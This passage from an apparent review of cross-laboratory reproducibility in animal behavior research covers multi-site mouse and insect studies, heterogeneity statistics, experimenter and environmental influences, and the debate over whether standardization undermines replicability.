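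In the second, green and brown meadow grasshoppers could sit on green or brown patches, and the researchers expected them to choose the color that hid them. In the third, red flour beetles chose between two kinds of flour. One contained secretions from beetles with working stink glands, and the other contained hardly any. These secretions protect against microbes but also signal crowding. The researchers expected larvae and adults to choose differently.

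The table gives the estimated effect in each laboratory, with the 95 percent confidence interval in parentheses. Each row has its own statistical scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Comparison | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Laboratory C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starved and fed sawflies, time motionless | −2.70 (−3.10 to −2.29) | −0.81 (−1.89 to 0.28) | −1.17 (−2.09 to −0.25) |
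| Starved and fed sawflies, distance | 4.01 (3.07 to 4.95) | 1.87 (0.36 to 3.39) | 4.25 (2.83 to 5.66) |
| Green and brown grasshoppers, patch choice | 0.34 (−0.13 to 0.82) | −0.04 (−0.44 to 0.36) | 0.17 (−0.18 to 0.51) |
| Larval and adult beetles, flour choice | −0.48 (−0.84 to −0.12) | −0.16 (−0.33 to 0.01) | −0.82 (−1.13 to −0.50) |

The effect differed significantly between laboratories in every row except the one for grasshoppers. Such a difference is a treatment-by-laboratory interaction, the counterpart of the strain-by-laboratory interaction in mice. Laboratories differed in how large an effect they found and whether they found one at all, but no two found significant effects in opposite directions.

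In the first row, Laboratories B and C have similar estimates, and chance could easily explain the difference. Yet C counts as a successful replication and B as a failed one, because B found no significant effect of starvation on time spent motionless. Laboratory A had designed the experiment, but its result differs most from the others, so experience with the species evidently didn't bring a laboratory closer to the average result. Converted from the logarithmic scale, Laboratory A's starved larvae stayed motionless for about 7 percent as long as its fed ones, compared with 31 percent in Laboratory C and 44 percent in Laboratory B.

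Mundinger and colleagues summarized the agreement by comparing each laboratory's results with the average over all three. In 10 of 12 cases (83 percent), the laboratory's result matched the average on whether there was a significant effect. In 8 cases (reported as 66 percent), the laboratory's confidence interval included the average effect. Both conditions were met in 7 cases (58 percent).

These percentages somewhat overstate the agreement between laboratories. Each laboratory's own data went into the average, which pulls the average toward that laboratory's result. Imprecise data also give a laboratory a wide interval, which is more likely to include the average. In the grasshopper experiment, none of the laboratories found an effect, which added three successes to every count. Without that experiment, the figures fall to 7, 5 and 4 out of 9.

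In the original experiment, green grasshoppers preferred green patches more than brown grasshoppers did. None of the three laboratories reproduced this result, but their agreement doesn't settle whether it was a fluke. The shared protocol differed from the original in cage size, patch brightness and other details, and the preference may depend on these. The new data are also limited, because in 85 percent of the 8,784 observations the grasshopper was on a wall, the lid or the grass and had chosen no patch.

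The researchers had predicted that tests involving more handling would vary more between laboratories, and the two sawfly measures partly fit this prediction. Software used video to measure how far larvae crawled, and all three laboratories found that starved larvae crawled farther. Only two found a significant difference in how long larvae stayed motionless after someone gripped and dropped them. But the effect of starvation on distance also differed significantly between laboratories, even though the measurement was automated.

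### Littermates in four German laboratories

Researchers disagree about whether to keep mice alone or in groups, particularly males, which may fight. In *Laboratory conditions matter*, Mallien, Munk and colleagues (2026) hoped to find an answer that held everywhere. They expected the effect of housing to be strong enough to show up in every laboratory, and living alone to be harder on females than on males.

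Laboratories in Mannheim, Heidelberg, Munich and Aachen each received 32 male and 32 female C57BL/6NRj mice at five weeks of age. The breeder had divided the same litters among the four sites, so the mice shared their mothers and first weeks of life as well as their strain. At each site, 12 mice of each sex lived alone and 20 lived in groups of four. After 25 days in these cages, they began a series of tests.

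All four sites used the same test protocols and apparatus, picked the mice up by the tail, and tested them at the same point in their daily cycle. The sites differed in food, bedding, rooms, cage sizes, background noise and staff. One expert in Mannheim, who did not know how each mouse had lived, analyzed the videos of the main behavioral tests from every site, so the disagreement on these tests can't come from different people scoring the mice differently.

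Housing had little effect on most of the tests when results were averaged across sites. For instance, its average effect on the distance mice traveled in the open field was 0.01 standard deviations. At individual sites, the effect was sometimes large. On the elevated zero maze at Site 2, females that lived alone spent 1.36 standard deviations less time in the open than females that lived in groups. At Site 4, they spent 0.64 standard deviations more, although that estimate, taken by itself, could be due to chance. A researcher with data only from Site 2 would have concluded that living alone makes female mice anxious.

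Some spread among the four estimates would occur even if housing had exactly the same effect everywhere. To allow for this, statisticians square each estimate's distance from the average, divide it by the variance expected from chance, and add up the results to get a number called Q. With four sites, chance alone would give a Q of about 3, one less than the number of sites. I² is the share of Q above that amount:

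I² = (Q − (number of sites − 1)) ÷ Q

For females on the zero maze, Q was 13.49, so Mallien and colleagues attribute (13.49 − 3) ÷ 13.49, or 78 percent, of the variability in the housing effect to differences between laboratories. This percentage refers to variability among the four sites' estimates, not among individual mice, and does not measure how large the differences are. τ² measures their size, and it was 0.52. Its square root is 0.72, so the true effect of housing on females at a typical site would lie about 0.7 standard deviations above or below the average effect.

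The values of I² depended heavily on the test and on the sex of the mice:

| Measure | Males | Females |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero maze, time in the open | 0% | 78% |
| Open field, distance | 67% | 0% |
| Open field, time in the center | 64% | 0% |
| Forced swim, time immobile | 75% | 34% |
| Burrowing, food pellets removed from a bottle | 54% | 0% |

(In the forced swim test a mouse spends six minutes in a cylinder of water, and researchers treat floating passively as a way of coping with stress.)

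The results show no obvious pattern that would help someone plan an experiment. The zero maze and time in the center of the open field are both supposed to measure anxiety, yet results differed between sites for females on one measure and for males on the other. With only four sites, each value is also very uncertain. A standard approximation puts the 95 percent interval for the 78 percent figure at roughly 40 to 92 percent. Still, four of the ten comparisons in the table were significant at the 5 percent level, when chance alone would produce an average of 0.5. These comparisons were not fully independent, because three of the four significant results came from the same males.

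The analysis may also overstate the differences between sites because it treats each mouse as a separate observation. The 20 group-housed mice of one sex at a site lived in only five cages, and cage mates tend to resemble each other. In the team's analysis of body weight, the cage accounted for 42 percent of the variance. If it accounted for as much of the variance on the zero maze, Q for the females would fall from 13.49 to about 9, which would still be significant, and I² would fall to about 67 percent. With the same adjustment, the differences between sites in how far males traveled in the open field would no longer be significant.

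Group housing also wasn't quite the same treatment at every site, even though the protocol was identical. Attacks after cage changes were rare at Site 1 and common at Site 2. At Site 4, 55 percent of the group-housed males had wounds, and the staff had to break up one group after a severe injury. Whether a mouse's three cage mates fought could explain some of the disagreement between sites in the males' results, but it doesn't obviously explain the females' results on the zero maze. Site 2 was the only site where females attacked one another, yet the grouped females there spent more time in the open.

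Drug experiments have less of this difficulty, because a milligram of a drug is the same everywhere. That may be one reason harmonization worked well for Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues but left so much variation in the housing study. Mallien and colleagues say they don't know whether their harmonization made the measurements more precise, since they had no group of laboratories working without it.

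In one case, harmonizing the measurement clearly helped. Staff at each site scored how elaborate the mice's nests were, and the Mannheim expert scored the same nests from photographs. At Site 1, the staff found little difference between females housed alone and in groups (0.29 standard deviations), but the expert found a large one (1.28), in line with the other sites. Site 1's bedding was good nesting material on its own, which may have confused the staff. In the expert's scores, grouped females built better nests at all four sites, though the difference at Site 3 was not significant. Each group had two pads of nesting cotton and four mice to build the nest, so the finding is weak evidence about their welfare, but one would expect such a large effect to repeat.

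### Which behaviors give the same answer in different laboratories

Researchers often suggest that results are likely to replicate across laboratories if they concern large differences between strains, behavior recorded in the home cage, or behavior learned through training, and that scores on anxiety tests are the least dependable. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

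Agreement between laboratories is strongest for large strain differences, which lasted for decades in the comparison by Wahlsten and colleagues, but even these have exceptions. *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* compared C57BL/6 and DBA/2 mice in several European laboratories. The strains differed strongly on all five tests, but on the zero maze DBA/2 mice showed more of a cautious stretching posture than C57BL/6 mice in Giessen and less in Munich. For most measures, the laboratory changed the size of the strain difference but not its direction.

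It is unclear how much testing mice in their home cages improves agreement between laboratories. *Measuring Behavior in the Home Cage*, a review of automated cages that record mice without an experimenter present, cites differences in activity between C57BL/6 and DBA/2 mice that were consistent across Aberdeen and Utrecht. But activity is also the most repeatable behavior outside the home cage, and these two strains have differed reliably in many experiments, so the cage may have contributed little. The same doubt applies to alcohol preference, the most consistent behavior in the 1999 study. In the housing study, I² for nest building was 73 percent with the staff's scores and 75 percent with the expert's, calculated over all eight combinations of site and sex. Some of that variation reflects a difference between males and females, but testing in the home cage clearly didn't guarantee agreement.

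*A Cross-Laboratory Investigation of Timing Endophenotypes in Mouse Behavior* (Mandillo, 2014) reports that when mice at several centers were trained on a task that depended on timing, every timing measure was reproducible across centers. Even small differences between two substrains (closely related branches of one strain) were comparable, which is stronger evidence of reproducibility than agreement about strains already known to differ. Training might help because it gives mice time to get used to the apparatus and the people, and produces many trials per animal, which reduces measurement error. However, timing is only one skill, and the mice made more errors during the light part of their daily cycle, so laboratories that tested at different hours could still disagree.

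Anxiety tests deserve their poor reputation, at least for determining which strain or treatment makes mice more anxious. The plus maze failed to give stable strain differences in 1999 and in the comparison across decades, and the zero maze produced the largest disagreement in the housing study. Measurement error is part of the problem, and a shared protocol won't fix it. Yet the zero maze results for males in the housing study agreed across all four sites, so a test's poor overall record does not mean that every comparison using it will fail.

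The size of the effect explains these results better than the type of test does. If true effects are normally distributed across laboratories, the chance that a laboratory's true effect has the opposite sign to the average depends on the average divided by τ. With a τ of 0.5 standard deviations, which is near the middle of the nonzero values in the housing study, an average effect of 1.5 standard deviations would be reversed in about one laboratory in 700. An average effect of 0.3 would be reversed in more than one in four, even if each laboratory tested enough mice to measure its own effect perfectly.

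## Which features of a laboratory change behavior

Laboratories that share a protocol still differ in staff, buildings, food and microbes, and researchers have suspected all of these of changing how mice behave. Showing that one of them does requires varying it while keeping everything else the same. To explain why differences between strains vary from one laboratory to another, a feature must also affect some strains more than others, because one that affects all strains equally leaves the differences between them unchanged. Few studies have tested both whether a feature changes behavior and whether its effect depends on the strain.

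### The experimenter

Jeffrey Mogil's pain laboratory had used the same test since 1993. An experimenter slipped a mouse into a pocket of cloth and cardboard, dipped half of its tail in water at 49 °C, and timed with a stopwatch how long the mouse took to pull it out. The average was about 3 seconds. The laboratory's archive held 8,034 of these measurements, taken by 11 experimenters on 40 kinds of mice. In *Identification and ranking of genetic and laboratory environment factors influencing a behavioral trait* (2002), Chesler, Wilson and colleagues used the archive to find out what the time depended on. Elissa Chesler's dissertation, *Use of Inbred Strains for the Study of Individual Differences in Pain* (2002), gives the full analysis.

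Chesler used a program that split the records in two by whichever factor left the least variation within each part, then kept splitting the parts in the same way. Each factor's score reflects how much variation it could remove, with the top score set to 100. The experimenter ranked first, ahead of the mouse's genotype.

Nobody had balanced the conditions in this archive, so it can mislead. If one person tests mainly strains that react slowly, that person will seem to cause slow reactions. The team therefore tested 192 mice of three strains on a single day in May 2001, with two mice for every combination of strain, sex, time of day, testing order and experimenter. The two experimenters were Mogil and a graduate student he had trained.

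| Factor | Score in the archive | Share of variance in the 2001 experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimenter | 100.0 | 34.0% |
| Genotype | 78.0 | 27.0% |
| Season | 35.8 | – |
| Cage density | 20.4 | – |
| Time of day | 17.4 | 3.4% |
| Sex | 14.6 | 0.4% |
| Humidity | 12.0 | – |
| Testing order | 8.7 | 2.8% |

(A dash means that the experiment did not vary the factor.)

Mogil's mice kept their tails in the water for 3.4 seconds on average, and the student's mice for 2.1. This 1.3-second difference was as large as the one between the fastest strain, C57BL/6J, and the slowest, A/J. But the 34 percent applies only to these two people, whose averages in the archive were already a second apart. Another pair might have differed much less, and in a 2022 trial the experimenter accounted for only about 5 percent of the variance.

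The interaction between strain and experimenter also accounted for 5.3 percent of the variance. Averaged over both experimenters, two strains typically differed by about 1.0 seconds, but the two experimenters' measurements of that difference typically disagreed by about 0.9 seconds. Roughly half of this disagreement could be a matter of scale, since the mice took about 60 percent longer with Mogil, which would also enlarge the differences between strains. The other half suggests that two people in the same laboratory on the same day can get different answers about how much strains differ.

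It isn't clear what the two did differently. Poor training is an unlikely explanation, because everyone in the archive had learned the test from one of them and could not collect data until their results fell within the usual range. Chesler, Wilson and Lariviere (2002), in *Influences of laboratory environment on behavior*, thought that people probably handled the mice differently and so stressed them to different degrees, and stress dulls pain in mice. The dissertation also mentions scent, reaction time, and how easily the experimenter got the mouse out of its cage. Having the same person test the mice in every laboratory removes all these differences, as a 2023 trial did across six.

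### Handling and scent

Handling clearly affects how mice behave. Chesler notes that mice held in a Plexiglas chamber and mice held in a cloth pocket can have very different times on the tail test. In *Taming anxiety in laboratory mice*, Hurst and West (2010) found that mice lifted by the tail avoided the handler and behaved more anxiously, while mice lifted in a tunnel or on an open hand approached voluntarily.

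A difference in method can't explain why laboratories get different results when they all use the same method. In the German housing study, for example, staff at all four sites lifted mice by the tail. They may still have differed in grip or speed, which a protocol can hardly specify, but these differences are only suspected causes.

Sorge and colleagues (2014) identified a cause that few protocols would have mentioned, the sex of the person in the room. Mice and rats were less sensitive to pain when a man was present, but not when a woman was. A T-shirt that a man had worn had the same effect, so his smell was enough. The smell set off a stress response that dulled the pain. *Effects of inter-individual variability in experimenters' sensitivity and training on behavioral assessment*, an article on how people rate balance disorders in rodents, lists androstadienone among the substances from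 men's bodies that could be responsible.

Later experiments confirm that rodents react to who is in the room, but they don't support a simple rule about male experimenters. *Sex-specific stress and biobehavioral responses to human experimenters in rats* (2022) reported that the heads of stressed female rats reached 34.4 °C with male experimenters and 32.9 °C with female ones. This fits the earlier finding, although head temperature is a sign of stress rather than a behavior.

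The mouse experiment in *Remote automated delivery of mechanical stimuli coupled to brain recordings in behaving mice* (2025) fits less well. A machine touched or pricked the animals' paws, so the experimenter's technique couldn't affect the result. After a pinprick, male mice moved the paw farther when one researcher was in the room than when nobody was. The smell of men had made mice react less, but these mice reacted more strongly, and the researcher with the larger effect was a woman. So few researchers took part that the experiment can't separate the effect of a researcher's sex from the effects of their other characteristics.

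The smell of men can therefore change pain scores, but this evidence doesn't establish how much it contributes to disagreements between laboratories.

### Cage mates, seasons and routine care

Testing order had the lowest score of the factors in the archive, but the team learned more about how it works than they did about most of the others. The first mouse out of a cage tended to keep its tail in the water longest. In an experiment with 32 mice, order mattered only when the experimenter returned each mouse to its cage mates after the test, not when tested mice went to a separate cage. The returned mice had probably alarmed the others through scent or through calls too high for people to hear.

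Order also changed how well morphine appeared to work. The first mouse taken from a cage needed 14.2 mg per kilogram of body weight to get half the maximum pain relief, and the fourth needed 22.0 mg. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about a drug's strength because one returns tested mice to the cage and the other doesn't.

Cage density ranked fourth in importance in the archive, but a direct experiment with 96 mice found no significant difference between mice housed in twos and in fours. The apparent effect of crowding in the archive may partly have come from testing order, because only crowded cages have a fourth or fifth mouse to test. More extreme crowding might still matter.

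Season and humidity may affect behavior. The mice lived under artificial light at a steady temperature, but the humidity of their room rose and fell with the seasons, and they generally reacted faster when the air was damp. However, a single experimenter could collect all of a day's data, so an apparent effect of humidity could really be an effect of the experimenter. Chesler estimated that establishing a yearly pattern would take at least two or three years of observations.

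Török and Bárdos (2026), in *Ethological Constraints and Welfare-Related Bias in Laboratory Mice*, add several features of routine care. Living alone stresses mice, frequent cage cleaning removes the scent marks that help keep a group stable, and experimenters often test mice in the daytime, when they are normally inactive. The review does not estimate effect sizes, so it can't show which of these features matters most when results differ between laboratories.

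Diet is one of the few features that researchers have directly tied to changes in strain differences. Chesler cites an experiment by Cabib and colleagues (2000) in which diet affected both the size and the direction of a genetic difference in behavior.

### Where the mice grew up

In the 1999 experiment, mice lived for weeks in the laboratory that tested them, so the data could not show whether mice in Albany behaved differently because of how they had lived there or because of the room and the people on the day of the test. Jaric, Voelkl and colleagues (2022) separated these explanations in *The rearing environment persistently modulates mouse phenotypes from the molecular to the behavioural level* by rearing mice in different places and testing them all in the same one. Since the test conditions were the same for every mouse, any consistent difference between the groups must have come from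 their earlier lives.

The team sent 90 pregnant C57BL/6J females from one colony room to five animal facilities, two in Hannover and one each in Bern, Münster and Zurich. Their pups grew up there for eight weeks with each facility's usual cages, food, bedding, lighting and handling. All the mice to be tested then traveled to a laboratory in Bern that was new to them. The driver bringing mice from the nearby Bern facility took a two-hour detour so that these mice would also experience a journey.

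After settling in for two and a half weeks, 120 of the mice began a series of tests, including the open field and a light–dark box, in which a mouse can choose between a lit and a dark compartment. The same experimenters tested mice from every facility, in a balanced order. The team had renumbered the cages and shuffled their positions to help conceal where each mouse came from.

The rearing facility accounted for 14.4 percent of the variation in behavior among males and 12.4 percent among females. These figures overstate the facility's effect because, unlike the effect sizes from 1999, they include the contribution of chance. Dividing 60 mice at random into five groups would account for about 7 percent of the variation (4 ÷ 59). The team also used the test scores to guess where each mouse had grown up, and was right for 58 percent of males and 53 percent of females. Chance alone would give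 20 percent, or more if the rule for guessing was based on the same mice.

Differences in body weight also lasted until the end of the experiment. Litter size, the ratio of males to females in the litter, and the number of mice per cage after weaning had no significant effect on weight or behavior, so they are unlikely to explain the differences. The experiment could not show which of the many remaining features caused them.

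Jaric and colleagues also looked for effects of the rearing environment in nerve cells from the hippocampus. They measured how accessible different stretches of DNA were, because this affects which genes a cell can use. They examined only males. Facility accounted for 55 percent of the variation at eight weeks and 37 percent after the mice had spent more than six weeks in Bern. With so few mice, chance would account for about 17 percent. Such changes could allow early surroundings to affect later behavior, but the experiment doesn't show that they did.

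The team used only one strain, so they could detect the counterpart of a laboratory effect but not an interaction with strain. The same design with a second strain could detect both.

In the 1999 study, shipped mice that had spent their first six weeks elsewhere behaved much like mice born in the laboratory, which is hard to reconcile with a strong effect of rearing. Perhaps five weeks in the new surroundings, partly during adolescence, overrode the effects of the earlier surroundings. Local rearing could also have shifted behavior in different directions in the three cities, and the shifts canceled out in the average.

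The German housing study used littermates that spent their first five weeks together, so differences in very early life can't explain why results differed between its sites. Later surroundings or the tests themselves must have contributed.

### Gut microbes

Mice pick up gut microbes from their mothers, littermates, food and bedding, and cage mates keep exchanging them, probably by eating each other's droppings. Witjes, Boleij and Halffman (2020), in *Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility*, explain that these influences and chance produce different mixtures of microbes at different breeders and institutes, and even within one institute. Two laboratories that order the same strain from different suppliers can therefore receive mice with nearly the same genes but different microbes.

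Food seemed especially important among the mice that Jaric and colleagues studied. Their microbes fell into two broad groups that matched the facilities' feed suppliers. At eight weeks, the facility accounted for about 29 percent of the variation in the mixture of microbes in both sexes. After more than six weeks in Bern, it accounted for 20 percent in males and 17 percent in females. But with five groups of six mice, chance alone would account for about 14 percent (4 ÷ 29), so the mixtures had probably converged more than the raw figures suggest, especially in females.

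Researchers have tied microbes to immunity much more firmly than to behavior. In one experiment described by Witjes and colleagues, C57BL/6 mice from the Jackson Laboratory had far fewer of one type of immune cell than mice from other sources, and a fecal transplant reversed the difference. In another experiment, mice from four suppliers differed in how easily they caught *Salmonella*, and researchers traced the difference to gut bacteria that compete with *Salmonella*.

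The evidence is weaker in a third case, which concerns bone. A team tested the same drug three times in similar mice from the same supplier, and bone density fell once, rose once and stayed the same once. The groups of mice had different microbes, which the team considered the most likely explanation, but the mechanism remained unclear.

Jaric and colleagues found that mice reared in different facilities differed in both their microbes and their behavior, but did not show that the microbes caused the behavioral differences. Food, cages and handling also differed between facilities, and any of these could have affected behavior without involving microbes. Microbes are still a plausible cause, because the researchers cite evidence that gut microbes can influence brain development and behavior, perhaps through substances that pass from the blood into the brain. To test this explanation, they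 propose feeding mice different diets, transplanting droppings and giving antibiotics.

### Why tracing the causes may never finish

Many small causes can add up to a large disagreement. Suppose 12 independent features of a laboratory each raise or lower the difference between two strains by 0.15 standard deviations. Their typical combined effect is

√12 × 0.15 = 0.52 standard deviations

which is close to a middling value of τ in the German housing study. Finding one of these features and making it the same everywhere would reduce the total only to √11 × 0.15, or 0.50. An experiment would need about 1,400 mice to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one feature. Larger causes are more worth pursuing, particularly if the remedy is as cheap as putting tested mice in a separate cage.

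Interactions make the search harder, because the effect of bedding may depend on the food, the strain and the person who does the testing. The 2001 pain experiment already had 96 combinations of conditions. Adding five more features with two settings each would raise that to 3,072, and the experiment would need 6,144 mice instead of 192. Testing one feature at a time takes far fewer animals but can't show how the features interact.

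Old records are cheaper than new experiments, but they contain only what someone thought to write down. Even in Mogil's archive, humidity was missing for 60 percent of the measurements and age for 44 percent. The archive also didn't record which other animals were in the room, though they can affect a mouse's behavior. Lima, Rosen and colleagues (2019), in *Urinary Volatiles from Pregnant Mice Produce Stress-Induced Analgesia in Male Mice*, were testing pregnant mice when they happened to notice that males in the same room had become less sensitive to pain and more inclined to bite. They then tested whether substances in the females' urine were responsible. Mogil (2017), in *Laboratory environmental factors and pain behavior*, calls such influences "unknown unknowns".

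In *Different data from different labs*, a fuller analysis of their 1999 experiment, Wahlsten, Metten and colleagues (2003) saw possible advantages in standardizing tests. But they concluded that laboratories could probably never become similar enough to guarantee identical results on a wide range of tests.

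## The argument that standardization narrows what a result shows

Wahlsten and colleagues doubted that laboratories could become similar enough to get identical results. Hanno Würbel had already questioned whether greater similarity was worth pursuing. In a short letter to *Nature Genetics* in 2000, titled "Behaviour and the standardization fallacy", he argued that standardization makes results easier to repeat but restricts the conditions under which they hold. By 2009 he and his colleagues were making a stronger claim, that standardization causes disagreement between laboratories. This second claim needs an extra assumption about how laboratories differ, and evidence for one claim doesn't always support the other.

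### The letter of 2000

Würbel's argument starts from phenotypic plasticity. Strains can respond differently to cage size or handling, so an experiment shows only how they differ under the conditions it includes.

Standardization excludes some kinds of mice and surroundings from an experiment. Suppose a laboratory has been testing mice of both sexes, between 8 and 20 weeks old, in large and small cages. If it switches to males only, its results no longer cover females. If it then tests only 11-week-old mice in small cages, its results cover only males of that age in cages of that size. Each step makes the mice more alike, so the average for each strain becomes more precise but describes a narrower group.

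Voelkl et al. (2020) use the term "inference space" for the range of animals and conditions to which a result applies. Laboratories narrow this range more than their methods sections show. In *A reaction norm perspective on reproducibility*, Voelkl and Würbel (2021) point out that some kinds of standardization, such as every laboratory's protection of its mice from hailstorms and cats, are too obvious for anyone to mention.

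If a laboratory standardized perfectly, all its mice of one strain would have the same genes, history and surroundings, and would behave identically. Testing 100 of them would then reveal no more about the strain than testing one. "If variation is zero, then every experiment turns into a single case study," Würbel told the journalist Alla Katsnelson, in *Are lab standards harmful?* A physician can't tell from a description of one patient, however exact, how other patients would respond. Würbel also compared standardized mouse experiments to a clinical trial that enrolled only healthy white 18-year-old men from a single place.

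The result of this perfect experiment would still be true of one kind of mouse in one environment, and anyone who recreated that environment would get it again. But this repeatability is not evidence that the result holds elsewhere. The letter's claim is that standardization increases replicability but reduces external validity.

Real laboratories never reach this limit, but Voelkl and Würbel describe a problem that grows as laboratories approach it. Inbreeding removes most genetic variation, good instruments reduce measurement error, and fixed housing removes the strongest environmental influences. Many weak influences remain, and they make up a growing share of the variation that is left. Suppose they account for 10 of 100 units of variance, and standardization removes 80 of the other 90. The weak influences then account for half of the remaining variance, although they still contribute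 only 10 units. Voelkl and Würbel say that many small influences can add up to one that is substantial in absolute terms, but they concede that in many cases they won't.

Würbel set out the argument at greater length two years after the letter, in *Behavioral phenotyping enhanced* (Würbel, 2002). He described every experiment as a compromise between complexity, which makes it resemble the real world, and abstraction, which makes it practical to run. Textbooks on laboratory animals generally favor abstraction. He thought this especially harmful in research on learning, memory and anxiety, because the environment influences these so strongly. He objected to "excessive standardization", which is a more moderate position than the word "fallacy" suggests, and he wanted researchers to vary the animals' genes and surroundings systematically.

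### From narrow results to conflicting ones

Würbel later argued that standardization can make results easier to repeat and still make laboratories disagree, because each laboratory standardizes to its own local conditions. A laboratory that houses all its mice in one room with one caretaker removes differences between rooms and caretakers from its own data. Another laboratory has a different room and caretaker, so these differences appear only when the two laboratories' results are compared.

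An invented example illustrates both claims. Suppose that strain A spends 5 seconds longer than strain B on the open arms of a maze if both strains live in enriched cages, and 5 seconds less if both live in bare ones. The table shows the true difference, A minus B, in two laboratories that differ only in their cages.

| Cages in use | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half enriched and half bare in both laboratories | 0 | 0 |
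| Enriched in both laboratories | 5 | 5 |
| Enriched in Laboratory 1, bare in Laboratory 2 | 5 | −5 |

If both laboratories use enriched cages, they agree that strain A spends more time in the open than the other strain, and neither discovers that bare cages would reverse the result. The letter of 2000 describes this situation. If each laboratory uses a different kind of cage, their results contradict each other, as Würbel and his colleagues argued in 2009. If both had used a mix of cages, they would have got the same answer, but the average difference of zero would hide the opposite differences in the two kinds of cage unless someone also looked at each kind separately.

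Agreement based on shared conditions can also be misleading in practice. In *Housing matters*, a 2002 conference abstract, Würbel says that mice raised in barren standard cages develop persistent repetitive movements. He cites evidence that these movements occur because the cages impair the function of the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures involved in controlling movement. If he is right, laboratories that all use such cages could agree for years on results that come from abnormal animals.

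Standardization causes disagreement only if, as in the table, each laboratory would otherwise contain a similar mixture of conditions. Laboratories don't get such a mixture just by being less strict. If Laboratory 1 owns only enriched cages, relaxing its rules about feeding times or the age of its mice won't show what happens in bare ones. The variation has to include the conditions that differ between laboratories, and researchers often don't know which those are.

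The kind of standardization also matters. According to Voelkl and Würbel, standardizing a single study mainly reduces variation within that study, whereas harmonization reduces variation both within and between studies. The drug experiments by Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues support this, since a shared protocol reduced the variation between laboratories. So the 2009 claim holds, at best, for conditions that laboratories fix separately, and standardization does not always worsen replicability.

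Würbel and his colleagues based their claim on existing data from 432 mice of three strains, which three laboratories had tested under different cage conditions. They sorted the mice into imaginary experiments, some with uniform conditions and some with mixed ones. Würbel told Katsnelson that the uniform experiments produced "almost 10 times as many false positives" as the mixed ones.

Earlier findings from the same three-laboratory project look less alarming. A bulletin from the 3R Research Foundation Switzerland, which funds research on reducing the use of animals, reports that differences between laboratories accounted for an average of 5.2 percent of the total variance, compared with 3.1 percent for differences between repeated runs. The laboratories had matched only their cages, enrichment, light phase and tests, and the bulletin cites this result as a reason to doubt that much stricter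 harmonization would make results more comparable. The 5.2 percent covers laboratory effects, not strain-by-laboratory interactions, so it doesn't contradict the later analysis, but it shows that the three laboratories were not drastically different.

### A model of one laboratory's result

A short formula separates what standardization changes from what it leaves alone. For two strains compared in laboratory j,

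observed difference = Δ + δⱼ + error

Here Δ is the true difference averaged over all laboratories, and δⱼ is the amount by which the true difference in laboratory j departs from that average. The values of δⱼ have a variance of τ², the between-laboratory variance of the effect. The error comes from testing a limited number of mice and has a variance of 2σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation among mice of the same strain and n is the number of mice per strain. As an estimate of Δ, a single laboratory's result therefore has a variance of

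τ² + 2σ²/n

Standardizing within a laboratory reduces σ, and testing more mice increases n. Both shrink the second term, and neither affects τ².

Suppose the strains do not differ on average (Δ = 0), τ is 0.5, and each laboratory tests 16 mice per strain. Let σ be 1, so that everything is in units of the scatter among mice before standardization. For simplicity, assume that all the variation is normally distributed and that researchers know σ exactly. The error variance is 2/16 = 0.125, so the standard error is 0.35. A difference is significant at the 5 percent level if it is larger than 1.96 × 0.35 = 0.69 in either direction.

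That threshold would give 5 percent false positives if δⱼ were always zero. But the observed differences vary more than the test assumes, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.125) = 0.61, so about 26 percent of laboratories report a significant difference between strains that do not differ on average.

Suppose that stricter standardization halves σ to 0.5. The standard error falls to 0.18 and the threshold to 0.35, but the standard deviation of the observed differences falls only to 0.53, because most of it comes from τ. About 51 percent of laboratories now report a difference.

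| | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest difference that counts as significant | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Laboratories that report a difference | 26% | 51% |
| Pairs of laboratories that report opposite differences | 3% | 13% |
| Second laboratory's estimate falls inside the first one's 95% interval | 58% | 36% |
| Typical gap between two laboratories' estimates | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Testing 64 mice per strain instead of 16, with σ still at 1, would produce exactly the figures in the right-hand column. If σ fell to zero, every laboratory would report a difference, half in each direction. This is the single-case limit again, in which each laboratory would measure its own strain difference perfectly but learn nothing about the difference in any other laboratory.

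Most of these reports would be correct as statements about the laboratory they came from. With σ at 1, about 98 percent of the significant results have the same direction as the true difference in that laboratory. A researcher in Albany who wrote "strain A was more active than strain B under our conditions" would almost always be right. The error comes from leaving out the conditions and writing "strain A is more active than strain B", which is a claim about the strains in general.

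The last row of the table goes against the stronger claim from 2009. Halving σ narrows the typical gap between the laboratories' estimates from 0.87 to 0.75, because it reduces noise and leaves τ² unchanged. Their conclusions conflict more often only because the threshold for significance falls faster than the gap does. Voelkl and Würbel suggest counting a replication as successful if its estimate falls inside the confidence interval of the original study. By that criterion, standardization lowers the success rate here from 58 to 36 percent, even though it brings the estimates slightly closer together. If τ were zero, the success rate would be 83 percent for either value of σ.

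The conclusion that standardizing pushes laboratories further apart also requires the premise about local conditions, which makes τ² itself go up. In the cage example, if the standard deviation among mice in the same kind of cage is 10 seconds, the strain differences of 5 and −5 seconds are 0.5 and −0.5 standard deviations. If every laboratory uses both kinds of cage equally, τ is 0. If half the laboratories use only enriched cages and the other half only bare ones, τ is 0.5. Standardizing the cages might do little to reduce the scatter within each strain. If the cages shift the two strains by equal amounts in opposite directions, it would fall only from 10.3 seconds to 10.

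The figures also depend on how the values of δⱼ are distributed. Voelkl and Würbel argue that a normal distribution is reasonable if many small, independent influences add up, but not if one strong influence dominates. They expect moderate departures from normality to matter little in practice, but in the cage example they would matter a good deal. If every true difference were exactly 0.5 or −0.5, about 29 percent of laboratories would report a difference at σ = 1, close to the 26 percent above. At σ = 0.5, 81 percent would report one, far more than the 51 percent above.

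A τ of 0.5 is near the middle of the nonzero values in the German housing study, so it's realistic for some behaviors and too high for others. If τ were only 0.1 and σ were halved, the share of laboratories that report a difference would rise from about 6 percent to about 9 percent. An average difference much larger than τ will rarely change direction between laboratories. So the model supports Würbel's warning mainly for small effects on behavior that varies a lot between laboratories.

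### The need for common standards

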